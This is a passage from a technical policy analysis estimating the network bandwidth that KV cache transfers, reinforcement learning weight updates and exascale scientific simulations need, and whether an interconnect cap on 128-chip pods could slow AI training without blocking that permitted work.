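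*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, confirms this scale with measurements of how fast several models produce KV cache on a server of eight H200s. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produced 60 Gb/s (7.5 GB/s). Sixteen such servers, or 128 chips, would together send out 120 GB/s, almost as much as Llama's gradient exchange.

| Model | Basis | KV cache leaving 128 prefill chips |
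|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Calculated, H100 | 20.6 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Calculated, H100 | 59 GB/s |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Measured on 8 H200s, scaled up | 120 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | Measured on 8 H200s, scaled up | 67 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid) | Measured on 8 H200s, scaled up | 16.5 GB/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T (hybrid) | Measured on 8 H200s, scaled up | 5.2 GB/s |

*All figures are one-way. The measured rows use prompts of 32,000 tokens.*

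The hybrid models in the table produce much less because only a few of their layers keep a cache that grows with the prompt, while the others store a fixed amount per request. Even the lowest figure, 5.2 GB/s, is 1/25 of Llama's training rate and several thousand times the rate for text.

Some of these ratios compare different models on different chips, but counting data per token avoids most of that problem. Prefill takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, so the same chips process roughly three times as many tokens per second. A cache of 70 KB per token therefore needs as much bandwidth between pods as a training run that exchanges about 0.2 MB of gradients per token. Llama's pods exchanged 6.2 MB per token, but Kimi K2's groups would need 0.26 MB and Trinity Large's only about 0.1 MB. For recent models with large training batches, moving the KV cache between pods can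 take as much bandwidth as ordinary training.

No single cap in both directions can allow this kind of serving and still slow training a hundredfold. If the operator used low-communication training with the full saving that Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod would need only 13 MB/s, so a link fast enough for even the smallest cache in the table would not slow training at all. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they left KV caching out of their experiments, so their results don't bear on this problem.

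### Keeping both stages in one pod

Defenders of a cap can answer that the KV cache doesn't have to leave the pod. The agreement could require the operator to handle both stages of a request in the same pod, and a low cap would enforce this even without that rule. With Llama 3.1 405B, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt is 16.5 GB. Moving it would take over two minutes at Lucid Computing's proposed 1 Gb/s and about 37 hours at 1 Mb/s.

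An operator could comply by running both stages on the same chips. Patel and colleagues found that separating the stages produced more tokens per chip at almost all speeds on NVIDIA's chips. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only when the operator served many users slowly. They attributed the limited benefit to immature software. Sharing chips would therefore reduce throughput in most cases, by an amount that depends on the model, the prompts and the speed users expect.

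A better option is to give each stage its own chips inside one pod, so that the cache travels over links the cap doesn't restrict. LMSYS did this with DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on 96 H100s, which would fit in a pod of 128. Each server generated 22,300 tokens per second, compared with 14,800 in DeepSeek's own service. For prefill, each LMSYS server processed 52,300 tokens per second and each DeepSeek server handled 73,700, but more than half of DeepSeek's tokens came from a stored cache and needed no new computation. (The unofficial copy gives DeepSeek's speeds as per chip, but the daily totals add up only if they are per server.) The comparison is rough because LMSYS ran a benchmark with uniform 2,000-token prompts, while DeepSeek served real users with longer conversations. Still, it shows that a 96-chip system can serve a model of this size efficiently without sending any cache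 outside the system.

The operator does lose some flexibility. The balance between prompts and answers shifts during the day, and a large cluster can even this out better than a pod can. The operator also can't put prefill in one building, on chips with fast arithmetic, and decode in another, on chips with fast memory. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates the gain from a design that sends only long prompts to a separate cluster of 32 H200s and leaves the rest to 64 H20s, a slower chip. It calculates from measured speeds that this would give 54% more throughput than 96 H20s with the stages already separated. Because H200s cost more, the gain at equal cost was about 15%. The link between the two clusters carried an average of 13 Gb/s (1.6 GB/s), about a thousand times the text traffic of a DeepSeek-R1 rack.

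A cap could also differ by direction. The KV cache goes only from prefill to decode, but gradient synchronization needs traffic both ways. A verifier could give prefill pods a fast outgoing link and a slow incoming one, and do the opposite for decode pods. A prefill pod could then send its gradients quickly but would receive the averages slowly, and a decode pod would have the reverse problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest setting separate incoming and outgoing limits based on a pod's declared use, although they don't apply the idea to the KV cache.

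The weak point of such a scheme is that an operator might switch a pod's fast direction. *Prefill-as-a-Service* periodically reassigns servers between prefill and decode as demand changes. If the fast direction could change as easily, an operator could send updates in one setting and receive them in the other. Low-communication training needs to exchange updates only occasionally, so the verifier would have to keep such changes rare.

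### Stored caches and model loading

Many prompts begin with text that the service has already processed, such as earlier turns of a conversation or a long document. A service can store the KV cache for that text and reuse it. On the day DeepSeek described, the KV cache for 56% of input tokens was already on disk. Without this reuse, the prefill chips would have processed 2.3 times as many tokens.

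If the caches are stored outside the pod, they have to cross its boundary. At DeepSeek's reported speeds and hit rate, 128 prefill chips would take in about 47 GB/s. DeepSeek built a storage system for this kind of load and lists peak cache reads of more than 40 GiB/s (43 GB/s) per server.

The operator could instead put the disks inside the pod and send returning users to the pod that has their cache. *Prefill-as-a-Service* uses a similar rule between its clusters: each cluster relies on its own stored caches when bandwidth is scarce, and the system copies caches between clusters only when bandwidth is plentiful. But with disks inside the pods, popular text has to be stored many times, and a user whose pod is busy must either wait or have another pod process the whole prompt again.

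Unlike serving text, loading a model moves a large amount of data but happens rarely. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 are 671 GB at one byte per parameter. A pod that loaded them once a day would receive an average of 7.8 MB/s, over five times the 1.4 MB/s that the rack needs for text. At 1 Gb/s the load would take an hour and a half, which an operator could plan for.

Besides a long averaging period or an occasional window at full speed, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts. That server would confirm that the agreement allows the model before passing the weights on. Storing approved models on disks inside the pod would reduce the number of transfers. Small adjustments need no exemption. For example, DeepSeek moves copies of its busiest experts between chips about every ten minutes during prefill, but only within a server.

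Any exemption should apply only to incoming data. If the link opened in both directions, an operator could use that window to synchronize a training run across pods at full speed. An incoming-only window would still let an operator deliver new weights from a hidden run, which is a reason to have the trusted server check the data it forwards.

### Images and video

Images and video contain far more bytes than text, although chips also take much longer to generate them. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small tests, image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s and video peaked lower. The tests used two servers with two older chips each, so a full pod of newer chips could produce many times as much traffic.

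Scher and Thiergart point out that a cap could allow images and video as input while restricting output to text, so a pod could have a fast incoming link and a slow outgoing one. Data-parallel training would still be slow, because each pod has to send its gradients out. Pods that generate images or video need a fast outgoing link, but their incoming link can be slow because it carries only prompts. A service that edits video needs high bandwidth in both directions, so limiting only one would not help. Scher and Thiergart also considered compressing media on one side of the pod's boundary and restoring it on the other, but they expect that to be difficult.

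## Where reinforcement learning falls between training and inference

Reinforcement learning combines the light traffic of inference with some of the heavy traffic of training. Developers use it after pre-training to make a model better at tasks such as mathematics, programming and operating software tools. It runs as a loop:

1. Inference chips, known as rollout workers, run the current model on a set of tasks. Each attempt is one rollout.
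2. A scorer grades the rollouts, for instance by checking a final answer or running tests on a program.
3. A trainer computes gradients from the graded rollouts and updates the weights.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the rollout workers, which start the next round.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes a run in enough detail to compare the traffic at each stage. In every round, the workers made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 rollouts. Even if every rollout had reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, the text sent to the scorer and the trainer would have totaled about 270 MB at two bytes per token, and each score is a single number. The new weights, which every worker needed, were 62 GB, over 200 times the size of the text.

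Gradients can add even more traffic if the trainer is large. The trainer in this run divided each round's rollouts into eight batches and updated the weights after each one. If several pods had shared the work, each with a full copy of the model, every pod would have sent and received 62 GB of gradients eight times per round, or about 0.5 TB in each direction. Prime Intellect, the company behind the run, kept the trainer in one cluster, so only text and weights had to travel between sites.

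Rollouts that use tools also exchange data with an environment such as a virtual machine. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on the model, describes running the heavier environments as separate services. If the model sends commands and gets text back, this traffic is also small compared with the weights.

### How much bandwidth a weight update needs

A rollout pod has to take in new weights at an average rate of

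*W* = size of the weights in bytes ÷ time between updates

Weights go to the pods, and only text has to come back. A pod that holds several copies of the model can receive one set of weights and distribute it internally.

Kimi K2's weights take up about 2 TB at 16-bit precision. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which the rollouts for one training step took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of the step, so the whole step took about 3.9 hours. To receive a full copy of the weights each step, a rollout pod would need 143 MB/s (1.1 Gb/s) of incoming bandwidth on average. That is about 100 times the text traffic of a rack serving DeepSeek-R1, but only about a thousandth of the estimated gradient traffic for pre-training Kimi K2. A newer rollout system cut the rollout time to 8,267 seconds, which would raise the average to about 200 MB/s.

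Most of those bytes are unnecessary, because few of the stored weights change in each step. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits, and most updates are too small to change the rounded value. Jiang and colleagues found that between 0.6% and 1.2% of the weights changed per step in six openly available models, and about 2% in later steps for two of them. Sending only the changes gives the rollout workers exactly the same weights as a full transfer.

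The saving is large even after counting the data that records where each change belongs. In a test where 3% of the values changed, Jiang and colleagues updated a model with 5.8 GB of data, 2.4% of the 247 GB that its full weights take. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a greater reduction, about 79-fold, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports about a hundredfold.

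At 2.4%, an update for Kimi K2 would be about 48 GB. A rollout pod would need 3.4 MB/s, about the same bandwidth as the text prompts for one busy GB300 rack.

| Traffic | Data per update | Time between updates | Average rate at the pod boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, Kimi K2 pre-training (estimated, 256 chips) | 2.2 TB each way | 15.9 s | 138 GB/s each way |
| Full weights, Kimi K2 | 2 TB in | 3.9 h | 143 MB/s in |
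| Full weights, INTELLECT-2 | 62 GB in | about 22 min | 47 MB/s in |
| Changed weights only, Kimi K2 (estimated) | 48 GB in | 3.9 h | 3.4 MB/s in |
| Text, DeepSeek-R1 on 72 chips (upper estimate) | none | none | 1.4 MB/s |

### Waiting for new weights or working with old ones

Average rates understate the bandwidth a synchronous system uses, because its rollout workers stop until the new weights arrive, and a slow transfer wastes time on every chip. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 this way, with the same chips alternating between rollouts and training. *Kimi K2* reports that a full update took less than 30 seconds. If the weights were in 16-bit precision, each copy of the model received at least 67 GB/s during the update.

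Other measurements make Moonshot's figure believable. *SparseRL-Sync* cites an update time of about 20 seconds for the company's software on thousands of chips. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending Kimi K2's weights from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips took 7.53 seconds. The transfer totaled 7.9 TB because the inference chips held four copies of the model.

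Such speed is convenient but not necessary for a long training step. Thirty seconds is 0.2% of a 3.9-hour step, and a transfer ten times slower would still take only about 2%. Jiang and colleagues found that moving a full model of this size between two Amazon data-center regions would take 87.5 minutes. They calculate that sending compressed updates instead would make a synchronous Kimi K2 step 1.4 to 1.5 times faster, so a synchronous run could send its full weights between regions and lose only about a third of its speed.

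The network isn't always the slow part, either. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step. Its network could deliver them to a server in about 0.7 seconds, but an update takes 18.6 seconds on average because the system must also gather, convert and load the weights.

An asynchronous system lets the workers continue with old weights while the new ones are on the way. The bandwidth then only has to keep up with the average data rate, but the trainer learns from attempts by a slightly outdated model. Before their main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether this does harm by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps. Its rewards rose as they did in a synchronous run.

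Developers differ in how much delay they accept. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system that sends updates between cloud providers over links of up to 10 Gb/s (1.25 GB/s) and strictly limits the delay to one step. *ECHO-2* (2026) lets the user set the limit. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) warns that many methods tolerate little delay, including a form of distillation in which a student model has to learn from its own latest outputs. Even a synchronous run may contain some older data. Moonshot, for example, pauses unusually long rollouts and resumes them in the next round, after the weights have changed.

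### Runs spread across sites

INTELLECT-2 tested the asynchronous design over the public internet. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. The company ran the training on its own cluster, while volunteers contributed rollout workers, the largest of which were full H100 servers. Relay servers delivered the new weights to all the workers in 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s (74 MB/s) per worker. The workers generated rollouts with weights that were two steps old.

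The training chips were rarely idle. Each round took them about 22 minutes, and in the experiment with shorter answers, enough checked rollouts were ready 22 minutes after each broadcast. The model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, scoring 78.8% against 76.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 67.8% against 66.1% on a programming benchmark. It did slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. The run is better evidence that the loop works over slow links than that training this way can add much capability.

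Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has since used a similar design to train its coding model. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the rollout workers were in the United States and Europe, and Fireworks AI, a company that serves models for others, ran the inference. The training cluster uploaded compressed changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the weights. No inference cluster needed a direct connection to the training cluster, and the uploads never delayed training.

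Cursor reports that Composer 2 offers a better combination of cost and performance than competing models on its own benchmark, CursorBench. This shows that a company can build a competitive product this way, but not how the distance affected learning, since the score reflects the whole system. Jiang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model asynchronously for 50 steps, sending either all the weights or only the changes. The average reward was 0.41 in both cases, even though they repeatedly shut down inference servers in the middle of compressed updates.

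### When a serving cluster resembles a training cluster

Inside one data center, developers usually have fast links and use them. In Hao and colleagues' test, the 128 chips used only for inference received weights at a combined 1,049 GB/s. The transfer lasted only a few seconds, but its rate was eight times that at which a pod of the same size received gradients in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example.

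Companies that only serve models may want the same capability. *TENT* (2026) reports updating models the size of Kimi K2 on a 256-chip serving cluster within tens of seconds, without interrupting service. An inspector checking the hardware would find a network fast enough for training, and one monitoring the traffic would see large bursts reach every server at once. But unlike pre-training gradients, weight updates go mainly one way, from the trainer to the workers, and come minutes or hours apart.

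The resemblance also creates a problem for permitted work. An agreement might allow reinforcement learning on smaller models, which often has shorter steps. Under Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 1 Gb/s in each direction, the 260 GB update in *FlashNext-RL* would take 35 minutes instead of 18.6 seconds. The operator could send compressed changes instead, but would then have to redesign permitted work that the cap was not meant to affect.

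### How much of training is reinforcement learning

A cap could ignore reinforcement learning if it were a small part of building a frontier model. Its share started small and has clearly grown, but nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the largest developers. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyze the chip and AI industries, write that the leading companies are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning and that major recent gains have come from it, but they don't give a percentage in that discussion.

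The clearest number comes from Cursor, a smaller developer. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Cursor said it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from the previous version of its Composer model and used more computing power to post-train Composer 1.5 than went into pre-training the base model. That would put post-training at over half of the total. But post-training can include more than reinforcement learning, and a company that repeatedly adapts one existing model may divide its computing power very differently from one that pre-trains the largest new models.

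Epoch AI, a research institute, says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute depends on whether compute is measured in operations or chip-hours. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pre-training, because inference uses chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If both phases used the same number of operations, reinforcement learning would then account for two-thirds of the chip-hours.

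Most of that time goes to rollouts. They took 87% of the Kimi K2 step, and in INTELLECT-2 they used about four times as much computing power as the trainer. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the proportion to rise. When all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, the trainer can't learn from them, so the workers have to keep generating attempts until they have enough useful ones. As tasks get harder and successes rarer, more attempts are wasted.

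### What a cap would slow

An interconnect cap designed for pre-training does not slow rollouts, because each copy of the model generates text independently. It may slow the rest of the reinforcement learning loop, depending on the weight updates and the trainer.

Weight updates are still large enough for a cap to slow some runs. At Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s, the full weights of Kimi K2 would take 4.4 hours to enter a pod, which would more than double the length of a synchronous step. An asynchronous run would slow only slightly, because the transfer would take only slightly longer than the step itself. Compressing the update to 48 GB would cut the transfer to about six and a half minutes, removing most of the delay even for a synchronous run. At Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s, the compressed update would take 4.4 days and make a synchronous step about 28 times longer, which is still well short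 of the hundredfold target.

Defenders of the cap have a better reply in the trainer, which synchronizes gradients just as a pre-training run does and so is slowed just as much if it has to span several pods. Suppose a cap makes the trainer's work take 100 times as many chip-hours and doesn't affect rollouts. If the trainer accounts for about a fifth of the work, as in INTELLECT-2, the whole run would take about 21 times as many chip-hours. If it accounts for the 13% of the Kimi K2 step that isn't rollouts, the figure is about 14. Pre-training would also face the full slowdown, but a developer who already had a strong base model wouldn't need to pre-train.

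Whether the trainer has to span several pods depends mainly on the size of the model. Applied Compute, a company that does reinforcement learning on large models, reports that a full training checkpoint for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 takes about 28 TB. That would fill the memory of 350 H100s with 80 GB each, so the trainer could not fit in a pod of 128. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its checkpoint takes about ten bytes per parameter. At that rate, Kimi K2 would need roughly 10 TB, about all the memory of 128 H100s, before counting any working space. A 32-billion-parameter model like INTELLECT-2 would need only about 0.3 TB and fit easily.

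LoRA lowers the requirement further. LMSYS (2026) used it for reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, with the trainer and the rollouts on the same chips. In 12 hours, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. This gain was much larger than INTELLECT-2's, though it was measured on only one narrow benchmark.

If the trainer fits in one pod, the cap limits the size of the run rather than its speed. One trainer pod can keep about four rollout pods busy with INTELLECT-2's proportions, or nearly seven with Kimi K2's. At 128 chips per pod, that is 640 to about 1,000 chips in total, and more if rollouts use their chips less efficiently than the trainer does. A larger run would have to spread the trainer over several pods and exchange gradients between them. As rollouts take up a larger share of the work, each trainer pod can support more rollout pods, so the cap allows larger runs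 at full speed.

No published test of an interconnect limit appears to have covered reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran pre-training-style workloads and ordinary inference on their two servers, but no reinforcement learning. One of the worst cases they want others to investigate is whether reinforcement learning can get past a limit and still make a model significantly more capable.

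## What exascale simulations demand of a network

Scientific simulation is the permitted work most likely to contradict the second premise. Unlike chips running separate copies of a language model, chips simulating one physical system must all exchange data during the run. The largest simulations run on exascale supercomputers, which perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second or more. Examples are Frontier and El Capitan in the United States and JUPITER in Germany.

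### Three communication patterns

*Resource Allocation in HyperX Networks* (2026), a study of supercomputer networks, represents both scientific and AI workloads with three communication patterns: exchanges between neighbors, all-reduce and all-to-all.

Neighbor exchange arises when a simulation divides space into a grid of cells and gives each chip a block of them. To update a cell, a chip needs the values in nearby cells, and at the edge of a block some of those cells belong to another chip. Neighboring chips therefore swap copies of their outermost layers before each update. When blocks are large, these layers contain many megabytes and bandwidth limits the exchange, but latency matters more as blocks shrink because the fixed delay of each message takes up more of the time.

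Global sums give every chip a number that depends on all the cells, such as the total energy. A similar operation finds the fastest flow anywhere on the grid, which determines how long the next time step can safely be. Both use an all-reduce, as gradient averaging does in training, but on a few bytes instead of hundreds of gigabytes, so latency limits their speed. *The ExaNeSt Prototype* (2023) reports that an all-reduce of 256 bytes among 16 processes took 6.8 microseconds even with special hardware. A 1 Gb/s link needs two microseconds to carry 256 bytes, so a bandwidth cap would hardly affect such sums unless the device enforcing it delayed every message.

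Transposes occur in codes that describe a flow as a sum of waves, which makes derivatives easy to calculate. Converting between grid values and waves takes a fast Fourier transform along each of the three directions. A chip can transform a line of grid points only if it holds the whole line. It can start with complete lines in two directions, but then the chips have to redistribute the entire data set so that each has complete lines in the third. This transpose is an all-to-all exchange, and bandwidth usually limits it. Since each chip divides its data among all the others, adding chips makes the messages smaller, and latency eventually matters too.

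### The surface-to-volume rule

In a neighbor exchange, computing time depends on the volume of a chip's block and traffic depends on its surface. A cube with *n* cells along each edge has *n*³ cells to update but only 6*n*² on its faces. Each chip therefore sends and receives data at an average rate of

6 × layers × values per cell × bytes per value × exchanges per step ÷ (*n* × computing time per cell)

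Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, give nearly all the numbers needed for an example. They simulated the exhaust of large arrays of rocket engines on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer built from NVIDIA GH200 chips. In one test, each chip held a cube of 1,098 cells on a side and took 4.46 nanoseconds per cell for each time step. Their method reaches three cells into the neighboring block and updates the flow three times per step. With five values per cell (density, energy and momentum in three directions) at four bytes each, the calculation is:

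- Data for one face: 1,098² × 3 × 5 × 4 bytes = 72 MB
- Data per step: 72 MB × 6 faces × 3 exchanges = 1.3 GB
- Step time: 1,098³ × 4.46 nanoseconds = 5.9 seconds
- Average rate per chip: 1.3 GB ÷ 5.9 seconds = 220 MB/s (1.8 Gb/s) in each direction

The real rate was probably higher, perhaps double. The test involved two fluids, which adds values to each cell, and the method also solves for an extra pressure term with up to ten passes over the grid.

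A chip's share of Llama 3.1 405B's gradient exchange is about 1 GB/s, but that figure covers only data leaving a pod of 128 chips, while the simulation's 220 MB/s also includes traffic between chips in the same pod. To compare the two on the same basis, suppose that a pod's chips hold a block of neighboring cubes, four by four by eight, in the middle of a larger simulation. Only 160 of the cubes' 768 faces are on the outside of the block and exchange data with other pods, so the pod sends and receives 5.9 GB/s, or 46 MB/s per chip. Training in Scher and Thiergart's example needs 131 GB/s per pod, about 22 times as much. That gap is substantial but well short of the hundredfold one that a cap needs.

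The gap shrinks when scientists spread the same problem over more chips to get an answer sooner. With eight times as many chips, each cube is 549 cells on a side. Each chip exchanges a quarter as much data per step but finishes the step in an eighth of the time, so its data rate doubles to 440 MB/s. With 64 times as many chips, the rate doubles again, and the pod would need 24 GB/s in each direction. Training would need less than six times as much.

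These figures assume that extra chips speed up the simulation in proportion to their number. Wilfong and colleagues found that, on a fixed grid, a 32-fold increase in chips gave more than 70% of the ideal speedup. When they enlarged the grid to keep each chip's cube the same size, they kept 98% of the ideal speed in going from 64 chips to about 9,200. That fits the calculation, since a 25 GB/s link would need only about 1% of each step to move 1.3 GB.

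### A simulation that needs more than training

Fourier transforms put much more strain on a network. Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues (2024), in *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations*, describe a turbulence code for Frontier that handles a cube of 32,768 grid points on a side, or 35 trillion points. They ran it on 4,096 of the machine's servers (nodes), each with four AMD GPUs. In their best-documented test at this size, all-to-all communication took 8.48 seconds of each 12.07-second time step, or 70%.

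Each of these GPUs has two dies that software treats as separate chips, and each die held about a billion grid points. Transposing one variable moved 4.3 GB per die, and the algorithm does this 14 times per step. The total is 60 GB per die per step, an average of 5 GB/s per die or 10 GB/s per GPU in each direction.

Grouping neighboring blocks in one pod doesn't help here, because each die sends an equal share of its data to all 32,768 dies. A pod of 128 GPUs would send over 99% of its data outside the pod.

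| Workload | Average per chip at the pod boundary, each direction | Average per 128-chip pod, each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B training | 1 GB/s | 131 GB/s |
| Rocket exhaust, 1,098³ cells per chip | 0.05 GB/s | 5.9 GB/s |
| Rocket exhaust, same grid on 64 times as many chips | 0.18 GB/s | 24 GB/s |
| Turbulence, 32,768³ grid points | 10 GB/s | 1,300 GB/s |

*A chip is one H100, one GH200 or one of Frontier's two-die GPUs. All rows except the measured step time behind the last are calculated.*

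The turbulence code thus needs about ten times as much boundary bandwidth as training. This understates its needs, because the network was already limiting its speed. Computation took only 3.6 seconds per step, and to keep up, the network would have had to deliver 17 GB/s to each die, which is above its theoretical peak of 12.5 GB/s.

Using more chips leaves the data rate per chip about the same, because the data and the computing time per chip shrink together. On a grid of 8,192 points per side, Yeung and colleagues went from 64 nodes to 512 and cut the time per step from 10.5 seconds to 1.2. Communication took about three-quarters of the time in both cases. The largest grid scaled less well, with a doubling from 4,096 nodes to 8,192 achieving only 72 to 80% of the ideal speedup, because the messages became small and traffic from other jobs interfered.

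Any cap that slows ordinary training would also slow this code. If Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s applied to groups of 72 Frontier GPUs, for instance, one time step would take about 19 hours. The code is also an expected use of the machine. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) includes it among the programs that specialists adapted for Frontier in advance.

### The networks of three supercomputers

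Frontier, El Capitan and JUPITER have different chips but almost the same network speed per node. The *Frontier User Guide* from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) lists four network cards per node, each running at 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) lists the same number and speed for El Capitan. A Jülich presentation in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) lists four 200 Gb/s links per JUPITER node.

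| Machine | Nodes | Chips per node | Network per node, each direction | Network per chip, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | about 9,400 | 4 AMD MI250X | 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) | 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s) |
| El Capitan | about 11,500 | 4 AMD MI300A | 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) | 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s) |
| JUPITER | about 6,000 | 4 NVIDIA GH200 | 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) | 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s) |

A slide in LLNL's *Getting started March 2026* (2026) also gives bytes where it should give bits. It labels El Capitan's network cards "200GB", which, taken literally, is eight times their actual speed.

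The links inside a node are faster. *Jupiter State Of Matters* (von St. Vieth, 2025) gives 150 GB/s in each direction between two GPUs on JUPITER. But only four chips share these links, compared with 72 in a Vera Rubin rack, so a pod of 128 chips would consist of 32 nodes joined by the ordinary cluster network. Frontier has a larger natural boundary, since its switches connect groups of 128 nodes, or 512 GPUs. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *PROGRAMMING SLINGSHOT AT SCALE* (2022), the links between these groups have 57% of the bandwidth with which nodes can send data into the network. The drop can be larger in practice. Yeung and colleagues cite tests in which a network card received 17.5 GB/s from nodes in the same group but only 3 to 8 GB/s from other groups.

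Each chip in these machines has half the network bandwidth of the chips Meta used for Llama, but about 25 times what gradient synchronization needs. A rule based on installed network speed would therefore have to treat a science machine as a possible training cluster.

### Language models on science machines

For years, researchers have used this capacity to train language models. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes work with models of up to a trillion parameters, the largest of which needed 24 TB of memory. Much of the work was finding the best mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism for Frontier.

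*Democratizing AI* (2025) estimates how long complete training runs on Frontier would take, based on the measured time per step. With 8,192 dies, about a ninth of the machine, training a model of 80 billion parameters on two trillion tokens would take 25.5 days. A 640-billion-parameter model would take 15 months. Both models kept more than 90% of the ideal speedup as the number of dies increased, so the network did little to slow training.

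A full production run followed on Alps, the machine that Wilfong and colleagues used to simulate rocket engines. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that training the largest version of Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025, took about three months and over six million GPU-hours. This was well short of the largest commercial runs, since Llama 3.1 405B took roughly five times as many chip-hours. The engineers had to do extra work to make Alps reliable enough for a long training job, but the same chips and links could serve both simulation and training.

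### Telling a simulation from a training run

An agreement could exempt simulations from a cap and have inspectors check that exempt machines weren't training models. Inspectors might look for 64-bit arithmetic, which most traditional scientific codes use and AI training doesn't need, but neither of the simulations above depends on it. The turbulence code uses 32-bit numbers. Wilfong and colleagues found no visible difference between 32-bit and 64-bit results. They also stored values in 16 bits to fit larger grids into memory, which changed the simulated flow, though the differences looked modest. An inspector who treated low precision as a sign of training would wrongly flag such simulations, and more codes are likely to use low precision because it saves time and memory.

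Message size is even easier to change. In the turbulence code, the data that one die sends another in each transpose falls from 64 MiB on eight nodes to 0.125 MiB on 4,096. Yeung and colleagues can also combine up to four variables in one message to make the timing steadier. The rocket simulation sends 72 MB per face in each exchange. Training software can likewise divide its gradients into messages of different sizes, so it could match any of these.

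The timing and direction of traffic also do little to distinguish simulation from training. Like gradient synchronization, the exchanges in a simulation are equally heavy in both directions and recur every few seconds. A step takes 5.9 seconds in the rocket example, compared with 6.2 for Llama, and the turbulence code's 12 seconds is close to the 15.9 estimated for Kimi K2. Neighbor exchange does have a distinctive communication pattern, since each block exchanges data only with those around it. But an all-reduce can also run between neighbors, by passing partial sums around a ring.

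Duration is a better clue. The largest rocket simulation that Wilfong and colleagues show used about 64,000 chip-hours, running for seven hours on 9,200 chips, while training Apertus took over 90 times as many chip-hours. But simulations can be long too. Yeung and colleagues expect to need many tens of thousands of steps, and 50,000 steps at 12 seconds each would take a week. Both kinds of job save their state regularly and can resume later, so an operator could divide months of training into jobs that each look like a short simulation. The inspector would have to work out which jobs belonged together and add up their usage over months.

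Scientific jobs that use AI blur all of these signs. A simulation can replace a computationally intensive part of its physics with a neural network, which brings low-precision arithmetic into a job that is still scientific. If the neural network keeps training during the simulation, its copies may also have to synchronize gradients. The particle-physics jobs at Fermilab already combine ordinary data processing with neural-network inference. OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists AI alongside modeling and simulation as the purposes Frontier was designed for, so a mixture of jobs there is normal.

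Inspectors could settle many doubtful cases by reading the code, but some operators could not allow it. El Capitan's main mission is to simulate the US nuclear stockpile, and a government would be very unlikely to show those programs to a rival's inspectors. A bandwidth cap was attractive partly because it would avoid such disclosure.

### Simulations that fit inside a pod

Most simulations are probably much less demanding than these. Before Wilfong and colleagues' work, simulations of interacting rocket plumes used at most about 10 million grid points, and a single GH200 can hold more than a hundred times that many. The turbulence code fits a grid of 2,048 points per side on one Frontier node and 4,096 per side on eight. The larger run would fill only a quarter of a 128-GPU pod, so a cap at the pod boundary would affect only loading and saving data.

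Some large jobs also need little communication because they consist of many separate calculations. *Survey-Wide Asteroid Discovery with a High-Performance Computing Enabled Non-Linear Digital Tracking Framework* (2025) describes a search that tests possible asteroid orbits against telescope images in large batches. Its developers look forward to El Capitan mainly for the memory, which would allow bigger batches. Because each orbit can be tested independently, different pods could presumably take different batches and exchange little beyond the images and results.

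But even a job that uses a small part of a supercomputer can be too big for a pod. The simulations in *Molecular Fluctuations Inhibit Intermittency in Compressible Turbulence* (2025) ran on 256 or 512 of Frontier's nodes, which is at most about 5% of the machine but 1,024 or 2,048 GPUs. Counting jobs also underweights the largest ones. The study used about 15,000 GPU-hours in total, less than a quarter of what the rocket simulation used in its seven hours.

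## How low-communication training narrows the gap

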